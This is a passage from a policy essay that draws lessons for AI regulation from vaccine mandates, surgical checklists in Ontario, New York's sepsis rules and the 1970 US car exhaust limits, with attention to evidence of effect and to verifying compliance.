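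These limits are looser than the conditions from public health ethics. Harlan quoted with approval a New York ruling that legislators may act on the common belief that a vaccine works, even though science may yet prove the belief wrong. A mandate can therefore survive in court without meeting the effectiveness condition. Jacobson's penalty was mild. Massachusetts fined him but did not vaccinate him by force. The usual penalty today, exclusion from school, also leaves the final choice to the family. In 1922 the Court allowed San Antonio to exclude unvaccinated pupils even without an outbreak.

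The Supreme Court decided Jacobson's case as a personal liberty case, decades before it applied the First Amendment's protection of religion to the states. Religious objections are now the main threat to school mandates. In 2025 the Court allowed religious parents to withdraw their children from lessons that used LGBTQ-inclusive storybooks. Chalkbeat's *Could a Supreme Court decision on inclusive storybooks change school vaccine laws?* (2025) reports that the Court then told an appeals court to reconsider, in light of that ruling, New York's refusal to exempt Amish families from vaccination. WKBW's *Chautauqua Co. Amish school at center of vaccine case* reports that the appeals court upheld New York's law again in June 2026 and that the families have returned to the Supreme Court.

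The Court has refused two emergency requests for religious exemptions. Homeland Security Newswire's *As SCOTUS Rejects Emergency Appeal for Religious Exemption to Vaccines* covers the first, from a New York mother. NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026) covers the second, from a father in Maine, which the Court refused on 3 December. Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch would have granted both requests. The father argued that a state which excuses some children on medical grounds should also excuse his son. But medical exemptions serve the law's purpose of protecting health, and few children need them, while religious exemptions have no such natural limit.

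### Why the last few per cent matter

How much one person's refusal affects others depends on how many other people have been vaccinated. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if each case infects fewer than one other person on average, which happens once the immune share of the population exceeds 1 − 1/R0. The resulting protection of people who are not immune is called herd immunity.

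Estimates of R0 for measles usually run from 12 to 18. If R0 is 15, more than 1 − 1/15 of the population, or 93.3 per cent, has to be immune. Two doses of the vaccine protect about 97 per cent of recipients, so coverage has to reach 93.3/0.97, or about 96 per cent. Health agencies generally use 95 per cent as a round figure.

| Share vaccinated | Share immune | People infected by each case |
| --- | --- | --- |
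| 90% | 87.3% | 1.9 |
| 95% | 92.2% | 1.2 |
| 97% | 94.1% | 0.9 |
| 98% | 95.1% | 0.7 |

Measles outbreaks start to shrink instead of grow once vaccination coverage passes a threshold between 95 and 97 per cent. This also protects babies too young for the vaccine and people whose immune systems are too weak for it. But when coverage is this high, parents rarely see measles, so vaccinating their own child seems to bring little benefit. Parents therefore have the least personal reason to vaccinate at the coverage levels where a few more refusals can let the disease return.

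The calculation assumes that people mix evenly, but in practice unvaccinated children cluster. *School Vaccine Coverage and Medical Exemption Uptake* (Correira, Kamstra and colleagues, 2024) found that 96.8 per cent of pupils in New York State outside New York City had all their required vaccines in 2018–19. In the average private school, the figure was 84.1 per cent.

### What the laws achieved

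Texarkana, a town divided by the border between Texas and Arkansas, provides an early natural comparison. In its 1970 measles outbreak, nearly all the cases were on the Texas side, where schools did not require the vaccine, according to Chalkbeat. Newer laws mostly tightened existing mandates, and their effects are harder to separate from those of the outbreaks and publicity that came with them.

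Until 2017, Italy required four childhood vaccines, but officials in Italy and France rarely applied the penalties, according to *Convergence on Coercion*. Measles vaccine was not one of the four, and coverage at age two fell from 90.4 per cent in 2013 to 85.3 per cent in 2015. A law of July 2017 raised the number of required vaccines to ten, barred unvaccinated children under six from preschool and introduced fines for parents. Measles coverage rose from 87.3 per cent in 2016 to 94.5 per cent in 2019, as Sabbatucci, Odone and colleagues (2021) report in *Improved Temporal Trends of Vaccination Coverage Rates in Childhood*.

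That study compares Italy only with its own past, so it cannot show how much of the rise the law caused. Coverage had already risen two percentage points in the year before the law. The almost 5,000 measles cases in 2017 probably persuaded some parents regardless of the law, and vaccine advertising campaigns tripled. Coverage also rose for most vaccines that the law only recommended. Enforcement was uneven. *The law on compulsory vaccination in Italy* (D'Ancona, D'Amario et al., 2019) describes regions that delayed the fines until 2019 and schools that accepted parents' own word until March of that year.

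France raised the number of required vaccines from three to eleven for children born from January 2018. It excludes unvaccinated children from nurseries and schools but does not fine their parents. *Assessment of the impact of the extension of vaccination mandates* (Lévy-Bruhl, Fonteneau and colleagues, 2019) compared babies born in early 2018 with those born a year earlier. Coverage for a first dose against meningococcus C, a cause of meningitis, rose from 39.3 to 75.7 per cent. Cases in infants fell from an average of 17 a year to 4, all in unvaccinated infants. *Impact of mandatory vaccination against serogroup C meningococci* reports no such fall for other types of meningococcus, so the vaccine was probably responsible.

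Lévy-Bruhl and colleagues also found that first-dose coverage of the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine rose among children too old for the new law, by 3 percentage points in a year compared with 0.3 the year before. Some of France's improvement therefore had causes other than the requirement, probably the government's information campaign and a new measles outbreak.

*Persistence of major socio-economic inequalities in childhood measles–mumps–rubella vaccination coverage and timeliness* (Scronias, Fressard and colleagues, 2025) followed 2.1 million children to the age of four. The share with two doses was 83.8 per cent for those born in 2015, 84.9 per cent for 2017 and 87.1 per cent for 2019. Only the 2019 group fell under the law. Had the earlier trend continued, coverage would have reached about 85.9 per cent, so a rough estimate of the law's effect is a little over one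 percentage point. The law also did less for poor families. Among children who received a first dose, the gap between low-income and other families in the share vaccinated late widened from 10 to 15 points. Part of the problem was the cost of having the vaccine administered and the difficulty of getting an appointment, which a duty on parents does not remove.

The California law is the best studied. The legislature passed it in 2015 after a measles outbreak linked to Disneyland, and from July 2016 it ended exemptions based on personal belief. *The 2016 California policy to eliminate nonmedical vaccine exemptions* (Nyathi, Karpel and colleagues, 2019) compares the state with a "synthetic" California, a weighted average of other states that matched its coverage before the law. Relative to this average, MMR coverage among children starting kindergarten rose by 3.3 percentage points from a base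 of 94.5 per cent. When the researchers repeated the procedure for states without such a law, only North Dakota showed a larger rise, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They also compared Californian counties with counties elsewhere and estimated a gain of 4.3 points, with the largest gains where coverage had been lowest.

Some parents obtained medical exemptions instead. In the state comparison, nonmedical exemptions fell by 2.4 percentage points, while medical exemptions rose by 0.4 points from 0.2 per cent. In the county comparison, nonmedical exemptions fell by 3.9 points and medical ones rose by 2.4. Correira and colleagues attribute the rise to the wording of the law, which let doctors grant exemptions for reasons, such as family medical history, that do not make a vaccine unsafe. New York ended nonmedical exemptions in 2019 and soon afterwards defined medical ones strictly. Coverage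 there rose by an estimated 5.5 points in private schools and 0.9 in public schools, and medical exemptions fell slightly.

California tightened its rules, and since 2021 doctors have had to file new exemptions in a state database. Permanent medical exemptions had fallen to 0.1 per cent by 2024–25, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Kindergarten Immunization Assessment, 2024-2025*. But the law does not require vaccines for pupils taught at home or in independent study without classroom lessons, or for pupils with special needs to receive some services. Unvaccinated children in these groups grew from 0.5 per cent of kindergartners in 2016–17 to 3.1 per cent in 2024–25. In El Dorado County, 96 per cent of children in classroom schools had all their vaccines, and 40 per cent of those in virtual schools did. Many families may have chosen remote schooling for reasons other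 than avoiding vaccines, since it expanded during the pandemic. California's MMR coverage was still 96.1 per cent, compared with 92.5 per cent nationally.

### High coverage without compulsion

Before 2018 most countries in Western Europe only recommended vaccines, according to *Mandatory vaccination of infants in France*. Some of them had higher vaccination coverage than Italy or France. In the late 2010s about 97 per cent of young children in Sweden and 99 per cent in Portugal received a first measles dose, though neither country required it. Sabbatucci and colleagues cite a European project that found no association between mandates and coverage across countries, but the project did not control for other influences.

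The comparison is weak evidence of what a mandate would do in a particular country. Governments tend to introduce mandates where coverage is low, so countries with mandates can compare poorly with others even if the mandates work. Voluntary vaccination is not always enough, however. In England, which has no mandate, fewer than 90 per cent of two-year-olds had received a first MMR dose by the mid-2020s.

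These countries do show that the answer depends on v, the coverage a country already reaches without compulsion. A law in Portugal could have added at most one percentage point. Italy's coverage was falling, and D'Ancona and colleagues report that earlier campaigns and attempts to improve vaccination services had not reversed the decline. Italy therefore had a much stronger case that a law was necessary, even though nobody can say exactly how much the law added.

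### COVID-19 and a changing justification

The first COVID-19 vaccines prevented about 95 per cent of symptomatic illness in trials, and early evidence from 2021 suggested that vaccinated people infected others less often. Governments required vaccination for groups such as care workers largely to protect the people around them. The evidence that vaccination protected others weakened as the virus changed. In mid-2021 American investigators found that vaccinated people who caught the Delta variant could carry as much virus as unvaccinated people who caught it. Against Omicron, which spread in late 2021, British health researchers found that two Pfizer doses gave less than 10 per cent protection from symptomatic infection after about six months. Protection against severe illness lasted much better.

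The vaccine still benefited the person who took it, but the argument from harm to others had become much weaker. Preventing severe cases still left more hospital beds for everyone else, but this benefit was smaller once most people at high risk had been vaccinated. In early 2022, England dropped its mandate for health workers and revoked the one for care homes because the government judged them no longer proportionate. Austria passed a general mandate for adults that February, suspended it in March before fining anyone, and repealed it in the summer.

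American courts had to decide whether *Jacobson* still applied. Chief Justice John Roberts cited it in May 2020 when the Supreme Court declined to block California's limits on worship. That November Gorsuch objected to using it so broadly, pointing out that Jacobson himself could have paid a small fine instead of being vaccinated. In January 2022 the Court blocked a federal rule requiring large employers to make workers choose between vaccination and regular tests, but allowed a vaccine mandate for health workers. Both 2022 decisions depended on what Congress had authorised.

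The dispute over transmission reached the federal appeals court for the western states in a case brought by employees of the Los Angeles school district. In 2024 a panel of the court held that Jacobson did not cover a vaccine that, as the employees alleged, did not stop the virus from spreading. A larger panel reversed this in 2025, reasoning that a mandate is lawful if officials could reasonably have believed that the vaccine protected public health, whether or not it prevented transmission. This standard keeps judges out of scientific disputes, but it may leave nobody obliged to reconsider a mandate when the evidence changes. Legislators can add that obligation, as Italy did by making its measles requirement subject to review every three years.

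### Whether compulsion breeds distrust

Before the French law took effect, several experts warned that it could turn hesitant parents into firm opponents. A 2016 experiment by the psychologists Cornelia Betsch and Robert Böhm gives some support to this worry. Participants made choices about two vaccinations for imaginary diseases. When the first was compulsory, those who already disliked vaccines were angrier and 39 per cent less likely to accept the second, which was voluntary.

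Evidence from Italy and France suggests the opposite. Take-up rose for most vaccines outside the mandates, including the human papillomavirus vaccine for French girls. The share of French people who disagreed that vaccines are safe fell from 41 per cent in 2015 to 24 per cent in 2018, and the share of hesitant Italian parents fell from 15.5 per cent in 2016 to 11.5 per cent in 2018. Both governments were also campaigning for vaccination, so these figures do not show that compulsion builds trust, but they do make a large backlash unlikely. In a survey described in *Mandatory vaccination*, more than two thirds of respondents agreed with the French law, although about 57 per cent called it authoritarian.

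Compliance with a vaccination requirement can also hide doubts about the vaccine. More than 90 per cent of French adults eventually took a COVID-19 vaccine, and for part of that time people needed a health pass to enter cafés or board long-distance trains. *The Influence of Social Media and Institutional Trust on Vaccine Hesitancy* reports that many of those vaccinated still doubted that the vaccine was safe or effective. The type of penalty may matter here, because Sabbatucci and colleagues warn that a parent who simply pays a fine no longer has a reason to discuss the vaccine with a doctor.

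### From persons to companies

The strongest objection to a vaccine mandate is bodily integrity, the right to decide what happens to one's own body. Because of it, a mandate needs a medical exemption, and requiring even a safe vaccine needs a strong justification. This objection doesn't apply to requirements on an AI company. The company's owners and staff still have interests at stake, but Harlan's rule that nobody may use property regardless of the injury to others applies to those interests too.

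Cost is the simplest of them, because it can be measured in money and a legislature can exempt small firms. Trade secrets need more care. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker could have a property right in safety data it had given the government, and that the government could owe compensation for publishing the data after promising secrecy. A law can reduce this problem by requiring that sensitive test results go to a regulator or an auditor and that only a summary be published.

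Speech is the least settled interest. American courts tend to allow laws that make companies state plain facts about their products. But in 2024 a federal appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, because those parts compelled companies to give opinions on contested subjects. Courts are probably more likely to uphold a duty to report the result of a specified test than a duty to say which dangers a company considers serious.

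AI laws could have the same problem with exemptions that California had. If a legislature exempts models used only for research, for example, companies will probably describe more of their models that way. Enforcement should be easier for AI laws, since only a small number of companies build frontier models, while California has to track almost 600,000 kindergartners a year.

Herd immunity has no counterpart in AI. Once about 96 per cent of people are vaccinated against measles, the rest are largely safe and do little harm to others. If nineteen of twenty AI companies test their models properly, their testing does not protect people from a dangerous model released by the twentieth, a company that may be in a country where the law does not apply.

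## Surgical checklists and sepsis rules in hospitals

A vaccine works equally well whether or not a child's parents wanted it. Many other safety measures work less well when people use them carelessly, so e_m, their effect under a mandate, can fall below e_v, their effect under voluntary use. Two hospital rules provide evidence on this. In 2010 Ontario began publishing how often each hospital used a surgical safety checklist, and deaths after surgery hardly changed. In 2013 New York State ordered hospitals to follow set procedures for sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs. Deaths from sepsis then fell faster in New York than in four other states.

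### The checklist and its first trial

The surgeon Atul Gawande and his colleagues at Harvard developed the checklist with the World Health Organization (WHO). It has 19 items, and staff go through them aloud at three pauses in an operation.

- Sign in comes before the anaesthetic. The patient confirms their name, the operation, the part of the body and their consent. A nurse and an anaesthetist check that the site is marked and that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working. They also check for allergies, breathing problems and a risk of heavy bleeding.
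- Time out comes just before the first cut. Everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the team confirms the patient, the site and the operation again. The surgeon describes the critical steps and the expected blood loss, and the anaesthetist and nurses raise their own concerns. The team also confirms that any antibiotics went in during the past hour and that the right scans are on display.
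- Sign out comes before the patient leaves the room. A nurse confirms the name of the operation, the count of needles, sponges and instruments, and the label on any tissue sample. The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

Some of these items are physical steps with a known benefit, such as giving the antibiotics, while others only make people talk to each other. Lucian Leape, a former surgeon and a pioneer of patient safety research, considers the talking more important. In *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), an interview published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, he says the point is to make everyone in the room feel responsible for the patient.

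Eight hospitals tried the checklist in 2007 and 2008, in places including Seattle, London, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients from before the hospitals introduced it with 3,955 from afterwards. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and major complications fell from 11 to 7 per cent. Each hospital had a local project leader and the support of its management. Staff received lectures, written materials or direct guidance, and the researchers visited every site.

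The study had no control group, and the death rates correspond to only about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after. Data from individual hospitals also make it hard to tell why patients did better. At one of the poorer hospitals, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent, as one would expect. At one of the richer hospitals, staff carried out six basic safety steps for 94 per cent of patients both before and after, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7 per cent. Better teamwork might explain this, but so might chance, or staff taking more care because they knew about the study (the Hawthorne effect). Complications fell by about as much whether or not an observer was in the room, which is some evidence against the Hawthorne effect.

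### What happened in Ontario

Britain's National Health Service started a national checklist programme within weeks of the study's publication. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report the share of operations in which they used the checklist, and it published each hospital's figures. Canada's hospital accreditation body made the checklist a required practice six months later.

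*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared surgical outcomes in the three months before and after each hospital's self-reported date of introducing the checklist. The data covered 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations. Deaths within 30 days or in hospital fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Complications fell from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. No single hospital had a significant change in deaths. Complications fell significantly in six hospitals and rose significantly in three, about what chance might produce among 101.

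The hospitals reported 92 per cent compliance with the checklist in the spring of 2010 and at least 98 per cent after that.

### Why the checklist did so little

Leape's explanation was that many teams did not really use the checklist. He wrote in the editorial accompanying the Ontario study, quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, that "gaming is universal" and that whoever keeps the record will make sure every box is ticked. In Ontario that person was often an operating room nurse. Bryce Taylor and Richard Reznick, who had led the Toronto part of the first trial, complained in Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* that nobody audited the figures. Taylor had been surgeon-in-chief at Urbach's institution, where colleagues and nurses repeatedly had to remind some surgeons to take the checklist seriously.

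Observers elsewhere have found large gaps between reported and actual use. Almost all British hospitals reported adopting the checklist, but staff followed its critical elements in only 9 per cent of observed cases, according to Gawande in *When checklists work and when they don't*. One Dutch hospital that made the checklist compulsory completed it fully in 39 per cent of operations. In Colorado, where hospitals described the checklist as standard practice, trained observers attended 854 operations and found suboptimal compliance (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015, *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*). *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 13 studies, found that teams started the checklist in more than 90 per cent of operations but completed the sign out in fewer than half. Nobody made such observations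 across Ontario, so the actual rate of use there is unknown.

Gawande and Leape also blame inadequate preparation. Ontario did not require team training, and of the 92 hospitals that sent the researchers a copy of their checklist, 83 used a standard version without adapting it. The programmes that Gawande and Leape admire took much more effort. American veterans' hospitals gave surgical teams a day of training, and deaths fell by 18 per cent compared with control hospitals. In Michigan, a project to reduce intravenous-line infections in intensive care required each hospital's chief executive to sign a letter of commitment, and staff trained for five months beforehand. Leape says that if he ran a state's health system, he would ask the legislature for $10 million to introduce this one practice.

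The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Of 101 Ontario hospitals, 97 had run some kind of special programme or education, although its quality is unknown. Urbach and colleagues reasoned that hospitals that adopted the checklist early were probably more enthusiastic about it, but found no larger benefit in those hospitals. If reluctance under compulsion had been the main problem, the early adopters should have done better.

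Ontario's low death rate is a less convincing explanation for the checklist's small effect there once day cases are excluded. The overall rate before the checklist was 0.71 per cent, already below the 0.8 per cent that the eight hospitals in the first trial reached with it. But about 60 per cent of the Ontario operations were day cases and a fifth were on eyes, and few patients die after these. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate was 1.71 per cent before the checklist, higher than the starting rate in the first trial, and 1.58 per cent after it, a fall of only about 8 per cent.

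The other possibility is that the first trial exaggerated the benefit. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) argued this in a reply to their critics, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They pointed out that halving deaths would be more than the checklist's parts could achieve together, and more than earlier estimates of how many surgical deaths are preventable. North American hospitals had also been marking surgical sites and monitoring oxygen for years. Studies that count only patients with a completed checklist are biased too, because teams tend to skip it in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die. (Haynes and colleagues avoided this last problem by counting every eligible patient in the rooms they studied.)

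Gawande replied that three months of data were too few to detect a modest benefit. He is right, since the Ontario results are compatible with anything from a 20 per cent fall in deaths to a 3 per cent rise. That range includes the 18 per cent fall in the veterans' hospitals, but nothing near the halving that had persuaded governments to act. Scotland's record is more encouraging, with a fall in surgical deaths of about 37 per cent, according to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. But Scotland introduced the checklist over several years as part of a national safety programme, so the fall cannot be attributed entirely to the checklist.

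### Ontario in the formula

The formula was Gain = H × (m × e_m − v × e_v) − C. Without the checklist, 0.71 per cent of the 106,370 patients in the later period would have died, so H is about 755 deaths. The study compares each hospital with itself before it had a checklist, so v is zero. Deaths fell by 0.06 percentage points, or 8.5 per cent of the starting rate, so m × e_m is about 0.085. If the fall was real, there were about 64 fewer deaths in three months. The mandate's share is smaller, because some hospitals had adopted the checklist before the ministry required reports and would presumably have kept it.

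The study gives only the product of m and e_m, so how many operations benefited from the checklist depends on how well it works when teams use it properly.

| Source of the assumed effect | Fall in deaths with proper use | Implied share of Ontario operations with proper use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial, all eight hospitals | 47% | 18% |
| First trial, four richer hospitals | 33% | 25% |
| Veterans' hospitals | 18% | 47% |
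| Ontario, if the hospitals' reports were true | 9% | 98% |

The deaths in Ontario fit every row of the table equally well, but the rows call for different responses. If teams used the checklist properly in a fifth of operations, the ministry could save many more lives through training and inspection, but there was little left to gain if they already did so almost every time. The official compliance figure would have suggested almost constant proper use whether or not that was true. Observers in a sample of operating rooms could have measured how often teams used the checklist properly.

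The rule may still have been proportionate. Taylor et al. estimate that a checklist takes two minutes, or about 3,500 hours of operating-room time over the three months, and saving 64 lives would easily justify that. But the ministry had little evidence that its rule was saving even that many lives.

### New York's sepsis rules

In April 2012 Rory Staunton, a healthy 12-year-old from New York, cut his arm in a gym class. He died of sepsis within days, after his paediatrician and an emergency department failed to recognise it. *Reducing the burden of preventable deaths from sepsis in Canada* recounts that his parents, who were politically well connected, campaigned for new rules. The state issued them in May 2013. Every acute care hospital had to write and follow a protocol for recognising and treating sepsis, with antibiotics within three hours and, for patients with signs of poor circulation,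 intravenous fluids within six. Hospitals also had to train staff and report to the state how well they followed the protocol and what happened to their patients. The state adjusts each hospital's death rate for how ill its patients were and publicly identifies hospitals that do better or worse than expected, according to *In-Hospital vs 30-Day Sepsis Mortality at US Safety-Net and Non–Safety-Net Hospitals*.

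Kahn, Davis and colleagues (2019) tested the effect in *Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality*, using the discharge records of about a million sepsis patients in 509 hospitals from 2011 to September 2015. Florida, Maryland, Massachusetts and New Jersey, which had no such rules at the time, served as controls. Because deaths from sepsis were falling everywhere, the researchers projected each group's earlier trend forward and measured how far the later results departed from it. They published their analysis plan before receiving the final data, which limited their freedom to pick a favourable method.

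By the tenth quarter after the rules began, New York's death rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than expected relative to the other states (margin of error 1.0 to 5.4). Estimates for the ten quarters ranged from 1.4 to 3.7 points below expected.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the adjustment for earlier trends. Before adjustment, the death rate fell from 26.3 to 22.0 per cent in New York and from 22.0 to 19.1 per cent in the other states, so New York's fell by only 1.4 points more. The adjusted estimate is larger because New York had been improving more slowly than the others before 2013, and the method assumes this would have continued. A comparison with only the states whose earlier trends resembled New York's gave a similar estimate, but it was no longer statistically significant. The estimated benefit was already 2 points in the first quarter, when the rules had barely begun.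 Hospitals may have started early because the state had announced the rules in advance, but something else may also have been helping New York.

Kahn and colleagues drew a cautious conclusion because New York started with a higher death rate than the other states. The rules may mainly have corrected poor care, so states with better hospitals might gain less. The study also cannot separate the effect of the protocols from the effects of the training and reporting that came with them.

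A federal rule gives more reason for doubt. In late 2015 Medicare, the government insurance programme for older Americans, began to measure whether hospitals gave sepsis patients a set bundle of tests and treatments. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* followed 117,510 patients in 114 hospitals from two years before the change to two years after. Doctors ordered more tests for lactate, a sign of severe sepsis, but the share of patients who died or went to a hospice did not improve. Box-ticking cannot be the whole explanation, because hospitals reported full compliance in only 49 per cent of cases on average, according to *State-level hospital compliance* (Kempker, Kramer and colleagues, 2019).

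### What hospitals reported and who checked

Under the checklist rule, Ontario's hospitals reported only the share of operations with a completed checklist. The staff who recorded completion worked with the surgeons they were judging, and no outsider verified the figure. Under the sepsis rules, New York's hospitals reported deaths as well as compliance. A hospital that followed the protocol only on paper would still have had its deaths counted, and researchers could compare the reported results with discharge records.

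Hospitals can manipulate even death figures to some extent, by diagnosing sepsis in patients who are only mildly ill or by sending dying patients elsewhere. Kahn and colleagues looked for both practices and found no sign of either. New York's hospitals also had to develop their own protocols, while most of Ontario's used a ready-made checklist.

These differences probably helped New York, but there were others. Prompt antibiotics act directly on the infection, and the evidence for them was stronger than for the checklist. New York also had more room to improve. The two cases therefore can't show how much better the Ontario rule would have worked with New York's reporting. They do show that a government that collects only regulated parties' own reports of compliance may be unable to tell whether a technique failed or wasn't used.

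Close monitoring can also do harm if the requirement is crude. In an editor's note published with Kahn's study, Demetrios Kyriacou recalls that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, set a standard that pneumonia patients receive antibiotics within four hours of arriving. Hospitals' payments depended partly on meeting it. Doctors then wrongly diagnosed pneumonia more often and gave those patients antibiotics they did not need. The Joint Commission later revised the rule.

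Regulators of AI will find New York's approach harder to copy. About 16,000 patients a year died of sepsis in the state's hospitals after the rules took effect, enough to reveal a change within a few years. The disasters that AI safety tests are meant to prevent are rare or have never happened, so a regulator cannot count them to find out whether the tests are working. It has to rely much more on evidence of what companies did, so the auditors who check companies against their own frameworks need to be independent even more than hospital auditors do. Leape also observes that patients bear almost all the consequences of medical errors, whereas a pilot is on the plane when it crashes. AI companies are mostly in the hospitals' position and are similarly tempted to treat a required test as paperwork.

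## Car exhaust limits and table saw brakes

Ontario and New York made rules about techniques that hospitals already had. Legislators sometimes go further and require a result before the technology to achieve it exists, as the US Congress did in 1970 when it told carmakers to cut the main pollutants in car exhaust by 90 per cent within five to six years. In the opposite case, federal regulators have never required a brake that stops a table saw when the blade touches skin, although it has been on sale since 2004.

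### The 1970 limits

By 1970 cars caused more than 60 per cent of American air pollution, according to an estimate quoted in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit's ruling on how the exhaust limits would apply. Drivers had little reason to pay for cleaner exhaust, because other people breathed most of it. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* recounts that Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, argued in 1970 that the government therefore had to shape the market.

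Federal officials had been able to set exhaust limits since 1965, but only ones that existing technology could meet. A company under such a law has little reason to improve its technology, since each improvement can bring a stricter limit. Progress was slow, and the health secretary testified in 1967 that the state of the art tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls, and the case ended in a settlement.

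The Clean Air Act amendments of December 1970 stopped tying emission limits to existing technology. Cars of the 1975 model year had to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed, and stay within the new limits for 50,000 miles. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later. MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history from the trade association of emission-control makers, notes that legislators knew the technology did not exist. Production of the 1975 models would begin in 1974, so carmakers had less than four years to comply.

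Economists call this kind of law technology-forcing because it aims to make an industry develop a solution it does not yet have. The 1970 Act set emissions standards but did not specify a device, so firms could develop their own or license someone else's (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2016).

Carmakers said that they could not comply. Lee Iacocca, then an executive vice president of Ford, warned that the bill could stop car production and threatened "the entire American economy". The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970* collects this and similar warnings. Congress took them seriously enough to include what Senator Howard Baker called a "realistic escape hatch". The head of the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the 1975 limits for one year if all of these conditions held:

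- The suspension was essential to the public interest.
- The companies had made all good-faith efforts to comply.
- The companies had established that effective technology was not available in time.
- A study by the National Academy of Sciences, together with other information, had not shown that it was.

### How the court divided the burden of proof

Five manufacturers applied for the suspension in the spring of 1972, and William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused them all in May. Of the 500 test cars he had data on, only one had met the limits, and none had been driven 50,000 miles. But he predicted that the companies could comply by fitting catalytic converters, devices in the exhaust system that burn off the remaining pollutants. To estimate a car's emissions at 50,000 miles, his staff multiplied its emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor for wear. They then adjusted for things the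 companies had not tested, such as traces of lead in petrol and one replacement of the converter.

International Harvester, Ford, General Motors and Chrysler went to court. In February 1973 the D.C. Circuit rejected the argument that "available" technology meant technology that was finished when the companies applied. The EPA could rely on a prediction if it had good reasons for it. The judges split the burden of proof. The companies had to produce the test data because they had the cars. They had done so, and their data showed that no car had yet met the limits for the full distance. Ruckelshaus wanted to set that evidence aside with a prediction, so he had to show that his method was reliable.

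He had not shown this. His wear factors for Ford were about 0.8, which meant that Ford's emissions would fall as its cars aged, while the Academy had used 2.5. General Motors had done little testing of the best converter, so his staff combined raw exhaust measurements from a General Motors engine with results from converters used mainly on Fords. The forecast that all three big companies could comply rested on one Ford, one Chrysler and a hypothetical General Motors car.

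The judges also compared the risk of wrongly keeping the limits with the risk of wrongly suspending them. George Allen, an EPA official, had argued that keeping them was safer, because the agency could relax them later if they proved impossible to meet, but probably could not bring them back if it suspended them needlessly. Judge Harold Leventhal disagreed. He reasoned that nobody would really shut down the car industry, since about one American job in seven depended on it. If one large company could not meet the limits, the government would relax them for everyone, and the company that had invested in compliance, which at the time looked likely to be Ford, would be left with cars that drove worse than its rivals'.

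A year's delay, on the other hand, would do modest damage, because the 1974 limits had cut hydrocarbons by 80 per cent and carbon monoxide by 69 per cent from uncontrolled levels. Leventhal added that if the 1975 cars were expensive and drove badly, people might keep their older, dirtier ones. He was less sympathetic to complaints about choice, and wrote that as long as buyers could get enough new cars, the "driving preferences of hot rodders" should not outweigh clean air.

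Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but thought judges were unqualified to assess the engineering. He would have required the EPA to let the companies question its assumptions and methods before deciding. If an AI company disputes a regulator's interpretation of a safety test, judges will also have to choose between assessing the technical evidence themselves and requiring the regulator to let the company question its methods.

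### A year's delay and the catalytic converter

The court sent the case back, and on 11 April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the one-year suspension with interim limits. The U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) reprints his reasons. He set stricter limits for California, which bought about a tenth of new American cars, so that every carmaker would have to fit converters there and learn to mass-produce them.

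| Limit, in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| National limit for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| Interim national limit for 1975 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Interim California limit for 1975 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Original limit for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

By then Ruckelshaus was more concerned about producing the converter than about its performance or price. Three of six General Motors test cars had met the original limits after 50,000 miles, and the whole control system would make a car about $160 more expensive than a 1973 model. But the industry would have needed more than ten million converters in the first year and had skipped most of its usual trial runs. He might have discounted warnings of production problems if only carmakers had given them, but two suppliers of converter parts, who stood to lose money from a delay, gave the same warning, and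 none of the other suppliers denied that production might run into trouble.

The two-way catalyst, which removes hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, arrived on 1975 models. The three-way catalyst, which also removes nitrogen oxides, followed in 1981, according to the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006). General Motors had warned that it might have to stop all production if it had to fit converters across its 1975 range, but it fitted them to nearly all its American cars that year and production continued. Congress and the EPA postponed the full limits several more times, and the original limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide took effect only in 1980 and 1981. The carmakers were therefore partly right that they needed more time, but wrong that the limits could not be met. New cars are now 99 per cent cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's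 *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

### When technology-forcing fails

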